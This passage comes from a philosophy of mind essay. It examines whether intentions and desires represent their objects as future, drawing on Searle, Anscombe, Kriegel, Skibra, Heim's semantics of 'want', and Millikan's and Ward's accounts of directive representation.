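Searle's account does not show that intentions must have future contents, because a content can entail something that it does not represent. On his account, the content of Nora's intention includes that the intention causes her to raise her arm. What an intention causes comes later than the intention, so this content entails that she raises her arm later, but it need not represent the action as later. Dummett's dancing chief, for example, represents the young men's bravery as something he brings about, but places it in the past.

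It is also doubtful that people represent the causal link at all. A small child who reaches for a biscuit intends to get it, but she probably doesn't represent her intention as the cause of her reaching. In *The Phenomenology of Memory*, Teroni makes a similar objection to accounts that explain our awareness of remembering by a thought about where the memory came from. If they were right, this awareness would require an understanding of how mental states explain one another, so memory could hardly be an original source of our idea of the past.

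Searle's best reply is that the causal clause states what it takes to satisfy the intention, and the child does not have to think it. I find this plausible for the child, but accepting it means giving up the argument for future contents. If the clause describes how an intention has to work, whatever the child thinks, then an intention is about the future because of what it does, as the function claim says.

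Perception and memory have the same directions of fit and causation, so something else has to separate them. Teroni argues that perception acquires information, whereas memory preserves information that the person acquired earlier. When Nora remembers raising her arm, she retains information from her earlier experience of raising it. A delay between the event and the state is not enough to make the state a memory. Teroni gives the example of a star's implosion, which somebody can see long after it happened without remembering it.

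### Intending to do what one is already doing

McDowell (2011) describes a prior intention as an intention to do something later, and adds that a person can act intentionally on the spur of the moment without one. Searle's example, as Kissine reports it, is somebody who impulsively stands up and walks across the room. Proust (2012), in *Action*, treats Searle's account of such unplanned actions as central to his theory. In these cases the only intention is the one in the action, and it concerns what the person is doing now.

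G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguished the intention to do something later from the intention in what one is doing now. If somebody asks Nora why her arm is going up, she can say "I'm getting the tea" without having to watch her arm to find out. Kissine describes Anscombe's idea that an agent has ordinary knowledge of her action's results and also practical knowledge of the action itself, which gives her access to the action by causing it.

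A defender of the future-content claim can rightly reply that an action aimed at reaching something has an end it has not yet reached. "I'm getting the tea" is true while the tin is still on the shelf, and Nora's arm is rising towards a place where it isn't yet. But this doesn't cover actions that keep something as it is. If a nurse asks Nora to hold her arm out and she does so for a minute, her arm is already where she intends it to be, and her intention keeps it there. The defender could insist that she intends only the moments still to come, but this fits her no better here than it did when she was fasting, since she intends the whole minute.

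Controlling a movement may still require some looking ahead. Kissine adopts another of Proust's proposals, that intentions in action are brain processes that start a movement when the situation is suitable and then monitor it. They compare the changes the agent experiences with the effects she expects from past experience, and adjust the movement. If this is right, Nora has short-range expectations about her arm even when she acts without planning. But these expectations describe how the movement will go and can be wrong, and they do not have to be part of what she intends.

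Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) starts instead from intentions about what to do later and explains them by our need to plan. Once Nora has decided on Monday to make tea at four on Tuesday, she can stop deliberating, buy milk, and turn down a dental appointment for the same hour. If the content of her intention did not include a time, she could not tell that it conflicted with the appointment.

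I think coordination is the best reason to include time in the content of some goals. But coordination requires a specific time, such as four o'clock, which doesn't by itself mark Nora's tea as future. She must also realise that it is now nearly four, or she won't get up. She would need a belief like this about the current time to be punctual for anything. Planning therefore requires her to keep track of which times are still to come, but that doesn't show that this tracking is part of her intention.

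### Time in the content or in the attitude

Suppose Nora remembers drinking tea. The content of her memory might include the past, as in "I *drank* tea". Or the content might be just her drinking tea, with the past belonging to the attitude of remembering.

Kriegel (2015), in *Experiencing the Present*, defends the second view with an analogy. Aaron believes that ghosts exist, and Baron believes in ghosts. Both are committed to the existence of ghosts, but existence is part of what Aaron believes, while Baron's commitment comes from the attitude of believing in something. Similarly, Kriegel says, someone who remembers rain remembers the rain and not its pastness. The attitude of remembering represents-as-past whatever is remembered, and perceiving represents-as-present whatever is perceived.

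Kriegel takes the view from Franz Brentano and developed it to solve a puzzle about time. According to the B-theory of time, events are earlier or later than one another, but no event has the property of being past, present or future. If seeing rain attributed presentness to the rain, then on this theory everything we saw would mislead us. Kriegel avoids this problem because on his view seeing attributes no such property.

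His view would also explain how Nora can recognise at four o'clock that she has got what she wanted. If tense belongs to the attitude, she wants, perceives and remembers the same thing.

Kriegel's account does not imply that wanting represents its object as future. He sets aside whether anticipation involves a distinctive experience of the future, because introspection is less clear about it. He characterizes the attitude of desire in terms of goodness. Someone who desires a piece of chocolate represents-as-good the chocolate, but her desire is not that the chocolate be good.

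I doubt that the attitude of wanting represents its object as future in the way that the attitude of remembering represents its object as past. If any attitude represents its object as future, expecting is the obvious candidate, and on Monday Nora both expects and wants her tea. Even if wanting did so too, we would still need goodness, motivation or Lauria's "ought" to say what wanting adds to expecting. Helen's desire about her singing would also have to be a different attitude from Nora's desire for tea.

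Intending seems to represent its object as something *to be done*, so a defender can drop the claim about desire in general and rely on intending instead. But "to be done" does not mean "future", because Nora also treats holding out her arm as something to be done while she is doing it.

Philosophers also dispute whether remembering represents its object as past in either way. Teroni agrees with Kriegel that pastness is not part of a memory's image-like content, because such content includes only what a person could perceive, and nobody perceives pastness. But Teroni also doubts that there is a feeling of pastness, and suggests that when we remember, we have a feeling of familiarity instead. Familiarity does not place anything in time, since Nora's kitchen feels familiar while she is standing in it. Kriegel could answer that remembering, whether or not it has a special feel, disposes us to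 judge that an event is over. That is plausible, but it explains pastness by the effect of remembering on our judgments.

In *the intentionality of memory*, Jordi Fernández returns to content, arguing that memories represent their own causal origin. If Nora sees a red apple and remembers it days later, her memory represents itself as coming from that experience. In *the experience of time in memory*, he explains that experience as awareness of this causal link. He considers a time traveller among the dinosaurs who remembers getting into his machine. That event is in the future by the calendar but in the traveller's own past, and Fernández agrees that memories always present events as past in this personal sense. The case suggests that when causal order and calendar order differ, memory follows causal order. Teroni's objection that such contents demand too much understanding is aimed partly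 at Fernández and seems to me the main difficulty for his account.

In *Remembering and Imagining*, Langland-Hassan explores whether remembering an event and imagining a future one are the same attitude. If they are, that would count against Kriegel, and only a difference in content could make Wednesday's memory concern the past and a daydream about next week concern the future. This would still leave open whether the attitude of wanting itself contributes a time, since Nora can have the daydream without wanting anything in it.

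### A difference that does not involve time

Attempts to separate memory from perception by content alone also face objections. David Hume thought that memories were fainter copies of perceptions. Teroni objects that remembering an event would then be more like seeing it in dim light than like seeing it in sunshine, which it isn't. Alex Byrne suggests that memories are less determinate than perceptions, so that a memory might represent a towel as red without representing an exact shade. But peripheral vision is indeterminate too, and remembering a towel is not like seeing one out of the corner of one's eye. On M. G. F. Martin's view, a memory represents the earlier perceptual experience as well as the scene. Teroni replies that when we remember a party, we are aware of the party directly, not through a past experience of it.

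Teroni does find particularity in the content of memory. When Nora remembers Tuesday's tea, she remembers that particular occasion and cannot choose which one her memory is about, whereas when she imagines an occasion, she settles which one it is by deciding what to imagine.

This matters for goals because what people want is usually less particular than what they remember. On Monday, Nora could not pick out which of the possible cups at four she would actually drink, and any of them would have satisfied her. Kissine holds that desires are always like this. He imagines seeing a woman approach, taking her for Mary, and wanting Mary to kiss him. The woman is actually Mary's grandmother, and a kiss from her would not satisfy the desire, because only an event that fits the description can.

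So wanting and remembering "the same event" may share less content than they seem to. The difference has a fairly simple causal explanation that doesn't require tense. Tuesday's cup had affected Nora by the time she remembered it, so her memory can be about that cup in particular. It had not yet affected her when she wanted it, so her desire could only be about a cup that fit some description.

### Objections to direction of fit

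Lauria and Deonna list the world-to-mind fit of desire among the dogmas they want philosophers to reconsider. Kissine's criticism is especially relevant to goals because it concerns the future. Suppose Nora believes that it will rain tomorrow, her neighbour wants it to rain tomorrow, and it stays dry. The world has not turned out as either of them represented it. We say that Nora was mistaken and her neighbour was not, but Kissine thinks this only redescribes the difference that direction of fit was supposed to explain.

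Searle gives the example of Cinderella, who looks for shoes to fit her foot, and the prince, who looks for a foot to fit the shoe. Kissine replies that a person who believes it will rain tomorrow is also waiting for weather that fits the belief.

I think the best way to distinguish Nora's belief that it will rain tomorrow from her neighbour's desire for rain is by how each responds to evidence today. If this evening's forecast is for a dry day, Nora should give up her belief, but her neighbour can go on wanting rain. Michael Smith used this kind of contrast to define belief and desire in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). Roughly, a belief that it is raining tends to go away when one perceives that it is not, while a desire for rain tends to persist and dispose one to bring rain about.

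David Sobel and David Copp's *Against Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire* (2001) gives counterexamples to definitions that distinguish belief from desire by how each tends to respond to evidence. Some people keep their beliefs whatever the evidence, and a fair-weather fan may stop wanting his team to win once it is losing. One can reply that the stubborn believer is doing something wrong and the fan is not, so the definitions should be based on how beliefs and desires ought to respond rather than how they tend to.

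Lloyd Humberstone's *Direction of Fit* (1992) explains the contrast in terms of background intentions. Someone who believes something intends not to believe it if it is false, and someone who desires something intends that it come about, given that she desires it. This account does not rely on bare tendencies, but it uses intention to explain direction of fit, so we cannot then use direction of fit to explain intention. It also seems to exclude animals that have desires but no intentions about them.

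Kim Frost's *On the Very Idea of Direction of Fit* (2014) denies that a single relation of fit runs in two directions. Beliefs ought to match the world, but the world does not seem obliged to match desires in the same way. An empty tea tin, for example, is not at fault for failing to match a desire for tea. A defender of direction of fit can give up the single relation and keep the two facts that motivated it, that beliefs should respond to evidence and that intentions guide action. These facts are enough to separate Nora's goal from her memory, although the separation now depends on what each state does.

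In Kissine's own repair, a belief about a particular thing must be caused by some contact with it, an intention must cause its object through a chain of intentions in action, and a desire requires neither. Tomorrow's rain cannot cause today's belief, so he suggests that a belief about the future is caused by a present event that could cause the expected one or that shares a cause with it. When he believes that he will get an ice cream, his own intention to get one can serve as the present event.

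This works well for memory and intention, but less well for desire. Kissine says that if he learns that the president of France dislikes oysters, he cannot keep believing that the president likes them, though he can still want the president to like them. That is true, but it is much like Searle's observation about correcting mistakes, which Kissine found unhelpful.

### Carruthers on desire

Some philosophers think desires are not so different from beliefs. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Alex Gregory defends the view that to desire something is to believe one has a reason to act, and argues that this is compatible with the usual contrast in direction of fit. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a post about his book *Explaining our Actions* (2025), Carruthers goes further and denies that desires have world-to-mind fit.

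On Carruthers's account, to desire something is to have a representation of it that includes pleasure. When Nora considers making tea, she imagines drinking it, and brain networks that evaluate outcomes produce some pleasure, which becomes part of her representation of the tea. Carruthers thinks that pleasure represents adaptive value, though not under that description, and that it does so by degrees, much as a sensation represents loudness. So a desire can be correct or incorrect, like a belief, depending on whether its object has the value it seems to have. In decision-making, desires contribute to estimates of how good each option would be, and only the resulting intention has world-to-mind fit.

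He qualifies this by saying that desires also include an automatic urge to move, which does have world-to-mind fit and leads to action unless the person inhibits it. But he says the urge affects deliberation only indirectly, for instance because resisting it is unpleasant.

Carruthers also says that desires are "distally directed", meaning that they are directed to the future, the past or counterfactual situations. He finds it unclear what it could mean to desire something one is aware of already having. This supports the non-actuality claim about desire, but it counts against the idea that desires must concern the future. When Nora deliberates, the tea is in the future because she is imagining what she might do next. If she imagined having kept quiet on Monday, the same process could give her a desire about the past.

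One reply to Carruthers is that a desire can be fulfilled without being correct. If Nora wants a cup of tea that would do her no good and her neighbour brings her one, her desire is incorrect but fulfilled, even if she never formed an intention to get it. Carruthers explains what makes a desire correct, but world-to-mind fit was supposed to explain what fulfils it. Philosophers also disagree about whether pleasure represents value. Carruthers (2023) names imperativism, which Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward defend, as the main competitor to his view. According to imperativism, pleasure and displeasure are more like commands than descriptions, so a desire containing them would be at least partly directive.

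In *Pleasure and (Affective Forms of) Desire*, Carruthers (2025) says that the ordinary notion of desire groups goals and intentions with emotion-like desires, which are a very different kind of state. His account of pleasure is about emotion-like desires, so its conclusions do not carry over directly to goals. The account is compatible with goals having world-to-mind fit, and it leaves open whether they represent their conditions as future.

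Nora's memory raises a further problem for Carruthers, who allows desires to be about past events. On Wednesday she remembers her tea with pleasure, so she is representing a past event with pleasure built in. Yet she seems to be enjoying a memory, and she need not want anything. I think he should reply that the pleasure in a desire helps her evaluate options, whereas the pleasure in the memory does not. But then the pleasant representation becomes a desire through its use in making decisions.

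## What sentences about wanting show about time

English treats time differently in reports of believing and wanting. On Monday we can say that Nora believes she *will* drink tea, but that she wants *to drink* tea, and the infinitive has no tense. This might suggest that the content of her want is timeless, while the fact that we usually take a want to concern something later might suggest that its content is future. Both arguments infer the content of a mental state from the grammar of a sentence about it, and grammar varies between languages more than wanting presumably does. Skibra, in *Desire Contents and Temporal Adverbs*, defends the view that desires have timeless contents, but he does not base it on the English infinitive, noting that in some languages verbs of desire take a clause with a finite verb, usually in the subjunctive.

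### What a report leaves out

Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, describe Millie, who is eating a chocolate chip cookie. She says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She could easily walk to the refrigerator, but she stays where she is. People are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. If any drink of milk would satisfy Millie's desire, she should be disposed to drink the spoiled milk, since she thinks it is the only milk available. She isn't, so her desire must have narrower conditions of satisfaction than "Millie wants to drink milk" suggests.

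A comparison by Grant and Phillips-Brown counts against the view that the sentence is false but useful. Two people at a party in London both say they live in Paris. Brigitte lives just outside the city limits and has to take the claim back if somebody presses her. Yannick lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, and doesn't have to. Millie is like Yannick, because wanting fresh milk gives her no reason to withdraw the claim that she wants milk.

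The philosopher David Braun disagrees about such cases. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, illustrates Braun's replies with Jamie, who says he wants a Persian rug. Jamie wants it for his living room, and his mother gives him one that hangs on a wall. One of Braun's replies is that Jamie has two desires, one for a Persian rug and one for a Persian rug for his living room, and that the gift satisfies the first. Farokhi Kakesh rejects this and thinks that "Jamie wants a Persian rug" has two readings, one of which concerns the kind of rug Jamie has in mind. They disagree about how many desires Jamie has and which of them his mother satisfied, but they agree that he wants something the sentence does not specify.

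A report of a desire can omit a time in the same way. Millie wants milk with her cookie and never says when, but she is not disposed to arrange a delivery for next March. So the lack of a time in the report is weak evidence that the desire has none.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a report can describe a time in terms the person would not recognise. In an example that Skibra credits to Andrea Bonomi, Leo will go to Rome on the day of Lea's dissertation, and Lia believes that she will go with him then. This report of Lia's belief is acceptable even if she knows only the date of her trip and has never heard of the dissertation.

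### "Want", "wish", "hope" and "intend"

"I wish I had been there yesterday" is ordinary English, while "I want to have been there yesterday" is awkward. In *(Counter)factual want ascriptions and conditional belief*, Grano and Phillips-Brown take this contrast to suggest that what a person wants must be simultaneous with the wanting or later.

The linguist Sabine Iatridou (2000) gives an example of the simultaneous kind: "I live in Bolivia because I want to live in Bolivia." The speaker knows that she lives there. If we take the sentence at face value, she wants something that is present and that she represents as already the case, so her want is a counterexample to both the future-content claim and the non-actuality claim about wanting.

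A defender of either claim can say that she wants to *go on* living in Bolivia. She may well want that, and it would explain why she hasn't left. But "I live in Bolivia because I want to go on living in Bolivia" is a stranger sentence than the original and a worse explanation. The original seems to mean that she is living where she wants to live.

Grano and Phillips-Brown also notice that gladness can't replace wanting here. "I live in Bolivia because I am glad that I live in Bolivia" sounds wrong, though they are not entirely sure why. A plausible reason is that a want can keep a person where she is, whereas gladness is a response to being there. If so, wanting and gladness play different causal roles even when they concern the same present fact.

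They propose that "want", "wish", "hope" and "be glad" all report a preference and differ, among other things, in what the person has to believe:

| Verb | What the person has to believe about the object | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Want | Nothing in particular | Nora wants it to rain |
| Wish | That it is not so | Nora wishes she had kept quiet |
| Hope | Neither that it is so nor that it is not | Nora hopes the letter arrived yesterday |
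| Be glad | That it is so | Nora is glad she lives near the shop |

None of these requirements involves time, and the last three verbs apply freely to the past. The restriction on "want" therefore looks like a fact about that one verb, and Helen's case shows how little follows from it. She would like to have sung well in her student days but doesn't know whether she did, so most English speakers would say that she *hopes* she sang well. Her state could still be like a desire even though English has a better verb for it than "want". But a philosopher who describes her as "wanting" to have sung well hasn't shown that desires can concern the past.

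"Intend" is more strictly about the future than "want" is. "I live in Bolivia because I intend to live in Bolivia" is odd unless the speaker means that she intends to stay. In "Nora intends to have made the tea by four", the infinitive is past in form, but the tea-making still comes after the time of speaking. But when Nora is holding out her arm for the nurse, we would say that she is doing so intentionally, and hardly ever that she *intends to* hold it out. If Anscombe was right that there is an intention in what a person is doing now, the verb "intend" covers only some intentions, and its restriction to the future tells us little about the others.

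### Heim's rule for "want"

Linguists have tried to say exactly when a sentence of the form "S wants p" is true. Lauri Karttunen observed that this depends more on the person's beliefs than on the facts. In an example from *Reasoning about want*, "Hannah wants it to stop raining" can be true if Hannah believes it is raining, even if it isn't.

Irene Heim's influential semantics (1992) builds on this dependence. Applied to "Nora wants it to rain tomorrow", and simplified a little, it works as follows:

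1. Collect every way the world might be, given everything Nora believes. Call this set *B*.
2. For each possibility *w* in *B*, find the possibility in *B* most like it in which it rains tomorrow, and the one most like it in which it stays dry. (If it already rains in *w*, the first is *w* itself.)
3. The sentence is true if, for every *w*, Nora prefers the rainy possibility to the dry one.

If Sim_w(X) is the member of X most similar to *w*, then "S wants p" is true when S prefers Sim_w(B ∩ p) to Sim_w(B ∩ ¬p) for every *w* in *B*. The rule involves tomorrow only if *p* does, and it does not require *p* to concern a later time. The awkwardness of wanting something about yesterday must therefore have another source.

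The rule does require *B* to contain both rainy and dry possibilities, because otherwise Nora has nothing to compare. According to *A theory of bouletic reasoning*, linguists have therefore proposed that "X wants P" presupposes that X believes P to be both possible and false. The second half is close to the non-actuality claim, but it is about the meaning of the word "want". Heim herself gave an example that is a problem for the first half, in which somebody wants the weekend to last forever while knowing that it will be over in a few hours. Iatridou's example of the resident of Bolivia is a problem for the second half, since the resident believes that what she wants is true.

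Heim dealt with one such case, in which John hires a babysitter because he wants to go to the movies tonight, and believes he will go because he intends to. Heim replaced *B* with the possibilities that fit what John believes will happen *however he chooses to act*, which include his staying home. The same change helps with Nora at lunchtime on Tuesday, who is certain she will drink tea only because she has decided to make it. It does not help with someone who wants rain tomorrow and is confident of getting it. Nor does it seem to help with the speaker in Bolivia, because no choice she makes now can affect where she is living now. Under the amended rule, she could want only to live there later.

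Grano and Phillips-Brown change the set of possibilities again. By their rule, a person wants something to be true if she prefers what she believes will happen if it is true to what she believes will happen if it is false. If she is already certain either way, the rule uses "would" instead of "will" for the alternative she has ruled out. In one of their examples, Wu believes he won't get a promotion, but he still wants it if he prefers what he thinks would happen with it to what he expects without it. Similarly, Iatridou's speaker wants to live in Bolivia if she prefers the life she believes she has to the life she thinks she would have if she did not live there. The comparison doesn't have to involve a later time, and she doesn't have to believe that she lacks anything.

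This rule explains well why the Bolivia sentence makes sense. But a rule for when a report is true does not tell us what the person represents, and this one probably misdescribes what the person wants in some cases. Suppose Johnson wants pizza, is unsure whether there is any, and believes that he will get heartburn if and only if he eats it. Then every possibility compatible with his beliefs in which he eats pizza is also one in which he gets heartburn, so the rule implies that he wants heartburn. Grano and Phillips-Brown acknowledge this problem, which they credit to the linguist Villalta (2008), and suggest combining their rule with theories that compare something coarser than whole possible worlds.

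Even the stress on a word can change whether a report of wanting is true. In a case adapted from Villalta, Poe, a Secretary of State, would rather negotiate with the really bad guys than bomb them, but would rather bomb the really bad guys than the pretty bad guys. "Poe wants to bomb the really bad guys" can sound true with the stress on "really bad guys", but it sounds false with the stress on "bomb". The stress changes only which alternative the hearer has in mind, not Poe's state of mind. Ordinary usage is therefore a poor guide to whether a comparative preference, such as Nora's for cold tea over stewed, amounts to a desire.

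### Stampe's tennis match

Other linguistic evidence concerns the word "satisfied". In a passage of *Defining Desire* (1986) that Skibra quotes, Dennis Stampe imagines that he has a tennis match tomorrow. He wants to win and thinks he will. If he is going to win, his belief that he will win is already true today, but his desire to win is not satisfied until match point.

Stampe's feelings while he waits don't explain this, as William Lycan (2012) shows with his own desire to be invited back to a university in New Zealand. Suppose the invitation is going to come, and he finds this out in advance and is delighted. His desire is still not satisfied until he is invited.

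Skibra argues from such cases to a view he calls *desire temporalism*, on which the content of a desire never includes a time. His reasoning comes to this:

1. A desire is satisfied when its content is true.
2. Stampe's desire is unsatisfied today and satisfied at match point tomorrow, so its content is false today and true then.
3. A content that includes its time, such as that Stampe wins on Saturday, does not change from false to true. If it is ever true, it is always true.
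4. So the content of his desire is just *Stampe wins*, with no time, and we assess it at one time after another.

Because the view covers all desires, a philosopher could reject it while accepting that some mental states have timeless contents. Skibra adds that desires can make sense of action only if their satisfaction can change. In his example, he wants to hear David Bowie's album *Diamond Dogs*, so he puts it on. Putting it on would have been unnecessary if his desire had been satisfied for all time, and pointless if it could never be satisfied.

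That last argument proves less than it seems to. Suppose it is already true on Monday that Nora drinks tea at four on Tuesday. It may be true *because* she will fill the kettle at ten to four, in which case filling it is not superfluous. Action makes sense if it can affect whether a dated content is true, even if the content never changes from false to true.

The first step is also open to doubt. Perhaps the event satisfies a desire, so that a desire for tea at four on Tuesday becomes satisfied then because that is when the drinking happens. We talk about predictions similarly. If Nora predicts on Monday that it will rain on Tuesday, we say that her prediction *came true* on Tuesday, although it was correct when she made it. We don't conclude from this that she predicted a timeless content. Stampe himself thought that his belief and his desire had the same content, his winning the match,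 and differed in some other way. Skibra thinks Stampe missed a consequence of his own observation, but the observation is also compatible with dated contents.

### Clinton and the two inferences

Skibra has a second argument, adapted from Mark Richard's *Temporalism and Eternalism* (1981). Richard wanted to show that beliefs have contents with a time in them. Here is an inference of the kind he used, in which Clinton is Bill Clinton:

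- Josef believed that Clinton was president.
- Josef still believes everything he once believed.
- Therefore, Josef believes that Clinton is president.

The conclusion does not follow. Suppose Josef formed the belief in 1995. He may have kept every belief he had then and also know that Clinton has left office. He believed that Clinton was president in 1995, and he can go on believing that for the rest of his life. If the content of his belief had been the timeless *Clinton is president*, keeping it would mean believing today that Clinton is president.

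Skibra replaces believing with wanting:

- Leni wanted Clinton to be president.
- Leni still wants everything she used to want.
- Therefore, Leni wants Clinton to be president.

This inference seems fine. If Leni wanted a timeless content, that would explain why, because wanting the same content today is wanting Clinton to be president today. In *On Content Uniformity for Beliefs and Desires*, Skibra (2021) concludes that beliefs and desires have different kinds of content, contrary to what most philosophers of mind assume. He considers whether uniformity could be restored by David Lewis's theory, on which the object of an attitude is a property that a person ascribes to herself, such as *drinking tea*. Such a property need not include a time. Skibra argues that the theory would restore uniformity only with a further thesis about desire, which itself needs defending.

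The infinitive doesn't seem to explain the contrast. "Josef believed Clinton to be president" also has an infinitive, but if Josef still believes that, it doesn't seem to follow that he believes Clinton is president now. This supports Skibra's view.

Still, Leni's report may be like Millie's. Suppose that in 1992 she wanted Clinton to be president for the coming term only, so that he could sign a particular bill. Then it is unclear whether she could "still want that" today, or whether the conclusion would follow if she did. The inference sounds good because we imagine her want as open-ended. An open-ended want might have no time in its content, or it might cover a long period, as when someone wants Clinton to be president from now on. Somebody who has wanted that since 1992 also wants him to be president today.

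### Wants with dates

Many reports of desires mention a time. In one of Skibra's examples, Jill wants to go to a concert that starts at 8:30 p.m. on July 31, 2023. This looks like a desire with a date in its content, and a single such desire would refute the view that no desire has a time in its content.

He strengthens the objection with an inference about John, who has a tennis match against Stampe in two weeks, expects Stampe to crush him, and so wants it to rain in two weeks. A week later John hasn't changed his mind, but it does not follow that he now wants it to rain in two weeks. He wants it to rain in *one* week. He has held on to a particular day, much as Josef held on to 1995, so we have to describe his desire in different words as that day approaches. Skibra admits that this weakens the support he drew from Leni.

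He replies that the date fixes *when* we should assess the content and is not part of it. The content of John's desire is just *it rains*, and "in two weeks" restricts the assessment to the day of the match. A shower this afternoon would make the content true, but at a time that doesn't count.

To fit this to the grammar, Skibra uses Dorit Abusch's theory of tense (1997), on which a report can pick out a time and then describe what somebody thinks about that time. "Mary believed it was raining at midnight" can be true if Mary looked out at midnight and thought it was raining, even if she had no idea of the hour. We use "midnight" to identify the moment, but it need not be part of her belief. Likewise, Skibra holds that "want" relates Jill to a pair consisting of a time and the timeless content that she attends the concert.

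The reply does show that a date in a report need not be part of the content. But Mary's belief was about the moment she was in, so she didn't have to identify it, whereas Jill, in early July, has to tell July 31 apart from August 1 to buy the right ticket. Suppose the orchestra repeats the programme the following night, and her brother Jack wants her to attend then instead. On Skibra's view, Jill and Jack want the same content, that Jill attends the concert, assessed on different days. Yet she buys a ticket for one night and he buys her a ticket for the other, so the difference between them must be in their minds as well as in our reports. We can reserve "content" for the timeless part of what Jill wants, but then we need another word for the part that determines which night she buys a ticket for.

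There is still a case for the division. Farokhi Kakesh discusses a man called Derek, who wants to swim when the Moon rises, but only if he still wants to by then. When the Moon rises, he no longer wants to swim, so he doesn't. Farokhi Kakesh holds that Derek's earlier desire is frustrated although Derek is not. This is consistent, but a strange thing to say of someone who changed his mind. If a date can fix when to assess a content, a condition could fix whether to assess it. The content *Derek swims* would come up for assessment at moonrise only if he still wanted to swim. Since he doesn't, his earlier desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated.

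### Contents without a time

If desire temporalism is true, the future-content claim is false of every desire. The content of Nora's desire on Monday is *Nora drinks tea*, which includes neither "will" nor "later". That content becomes true at four on Tuesday, so she can recognise then that she has got what she wanted. As the hour approaches, she only has to update her beliefs about the time.

But a timeless content doesn't point towards the future either. Skibra uses "desire" broadly enough to include wishes, and his account of dates should work for past dates as well as future ones. Nora's wish that she had kept quiet on Monday could have the content *Nora keeps quiet*, with Monday as the time of assessment. Something else has to explain why wanting tea concerns tea still to come, perhaps a rule that the time of assessment can be no earlier than the wanting.

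Nora apparently doesn't have to represent this rule to follow it when her goal has no date. It is enough that she keeps making tea while she takes *Nora drinks tea* to be false and stops when she takes it to be true, because what she does in the meantime can affect only what comes later. If she did have to represent the rule, a defender of future contents could rightly say that the rule is just the future-content claim in another place. A goal with a date requires more because, as with any plan, she has to represent the date and keep track of the present time.

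Timelessness also doesn't imply the non-actuality claim. The content of the Bolivian resident's desire would be *I live in Bolivia*, which is true whenever she assesses it, yet she still wants it. If Sam's desire to see Niagara Falls ends when he sees them, but hers continues while she lives in Bolivia, something other than the lack of a time in what they want must explain the difference.

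## What a state must do to count as a goal

If the content of Nora's desire is just *Nora drinks tea*, that content can't be what makes it a desire, because she could also believe or remember the same thing. The function claim is that the state is a goal because of what it does. To assess that claim, we need to know what a goal has to do and how this differs from what a memory or a perception does.

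### Descriptive and directive representation

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from Anscombe's example of a grocery list. Someone can use the list to decide what to buy or to record what is already in the bag. Millikan calls the list *directive* in the first use and *descriptive* in the second.

Millikan explains this contrast in direction of fit through biology. The *proper function* of a thing is, roughly, the effect that explains why things of its kind continue to exist. Blinking has the function of keeping foreign matter out of the eye, although many blinks keep nothing out. A representation is directive if it has the proper function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they produce its satisfaction condition. Nora's belief that there is an umbrella in the closet is descriptive. It can help her keep dry only if the umbrella is there, but it does not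 have the function of putting the umbrella there.

Since a thing can have a function it never performs, Millikan can count even the desire to square the circle as directive. Her account therefore covers goals that nobody reaches, which were a problem for the feedback theory of purpose.

Millikan's definition does not mention time, and her simplest example concerns the present. A hen that finds food calls her chicks, and they run to her. Millikan paraphrases the call both as a directive, "come here now and eat!", and as a description, "here's food now". She assumes that the call makes the chicks run directly, without their forming a belief about food, retrieving a desire to eat, and inferring what to do. The chicks eat a moment after the call, but the hen in the example has no separate call for food that will arrive later, so her call does not distinguish future food from present food.

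Millikan names such signals after the pushmi-pullyu, the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She thinks they are more primitive than beliefs and desires. An animal that represents facts and goals separately must be able to combine them by inference, because neither is useful without the other, but the chicks don't need this ability.

Millikan suggests that human intentions are probably pushmi-pullyu representations too. Nora's intention to make tea at four on Tuesday directs what she does, and she also relies on it as a description of her Tuesday when she turns down a dentist appointment. Millikan argues that it would be wasteful for the brain to make a second copy of a representation it already has for guiding action. She holds that an intention's directive and descriptive contents are the same, whereas those of the hen's call differ.

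This gives the future-content claim some support. A description of what Nora will be doing on Tuesday is about the future, so if the directive content is the same, it is too. But the argument applies only to plans that a person has settled on and uses in further planning, and Nora can want tea before she expects to drink any. Millikan also holds that content is an aspect of attitude, meaning that a representation has a satisfaction condition only relative to its function. If she is right, we can't identify a goal's content before asking what the goal does, and putting the future in the content differs less from putting it in the attitude than Kriegel supposes.

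### Goals and triggers

Some states direct behaviour without representing anything. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, the muscle it connects to becomes more likely to contract. Ward (2026) argues in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that the firing does not represent a command to contract. She calls it a *trigger*, a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour. In another example, which she borrows from the philosopher Carolyn Price, the heart's contractions distribute oxygen around the body, but it would be odd to describe the heart as telling the blood to distribute oxygen.

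The challenge in Ward's title comes from William Ramsey, who asked what a state must do inside a system to function as a representation. He worried that philosophers and scientists applied the term too freely. The immune system reliably reacts to infections, for example, but we would not say that its function is to represent them. Most answers to Ramsey concern descriptive states, and Ward asks the same question about directive ones.

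Her answer is that a directive state is a representation if and only if it can help to bring about an outcome through different behaviours. Suppose a man intends to get the last ingredient for dinner. He might go to the shop, ask a neighbour, visit the farmers' market or look in his garden, depending on the time of day and how much cash he has. His intention explains how he can get the ingredient in all these circumstances. The motor neuron has only one way of making the muscle contract, so we can explain its effect as simple causation.

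Ward adds that the state's contribution must be specific, so that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while she throws a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because she needs her balance for many other actions too. The state must also be able to produce its outcome through different behaviours, even if it never does. A brain state that has always produced grasping by the same movement still qualifies if it would produce grasping by another movement after the person lost a finger.

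William James proposed a similar test in 1890, as Gary Cziko recounts in *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter of his book *The Things We Do*. The test requires only that the end stays fixed while the means vary. Iron filings fail because they stick to a card that covers the magnet, while Romeo passes because he finds a way over or around a wall that separates him from Juliet. Some animals pass too. Rats that had learned to swim through a maze for food needed only one run to do as well when a raised floor made them wade. James described the mark of a mind as the "pursuance of future ends", but Romeo passes the test whether or not he represents the meeting with Juliet as future.

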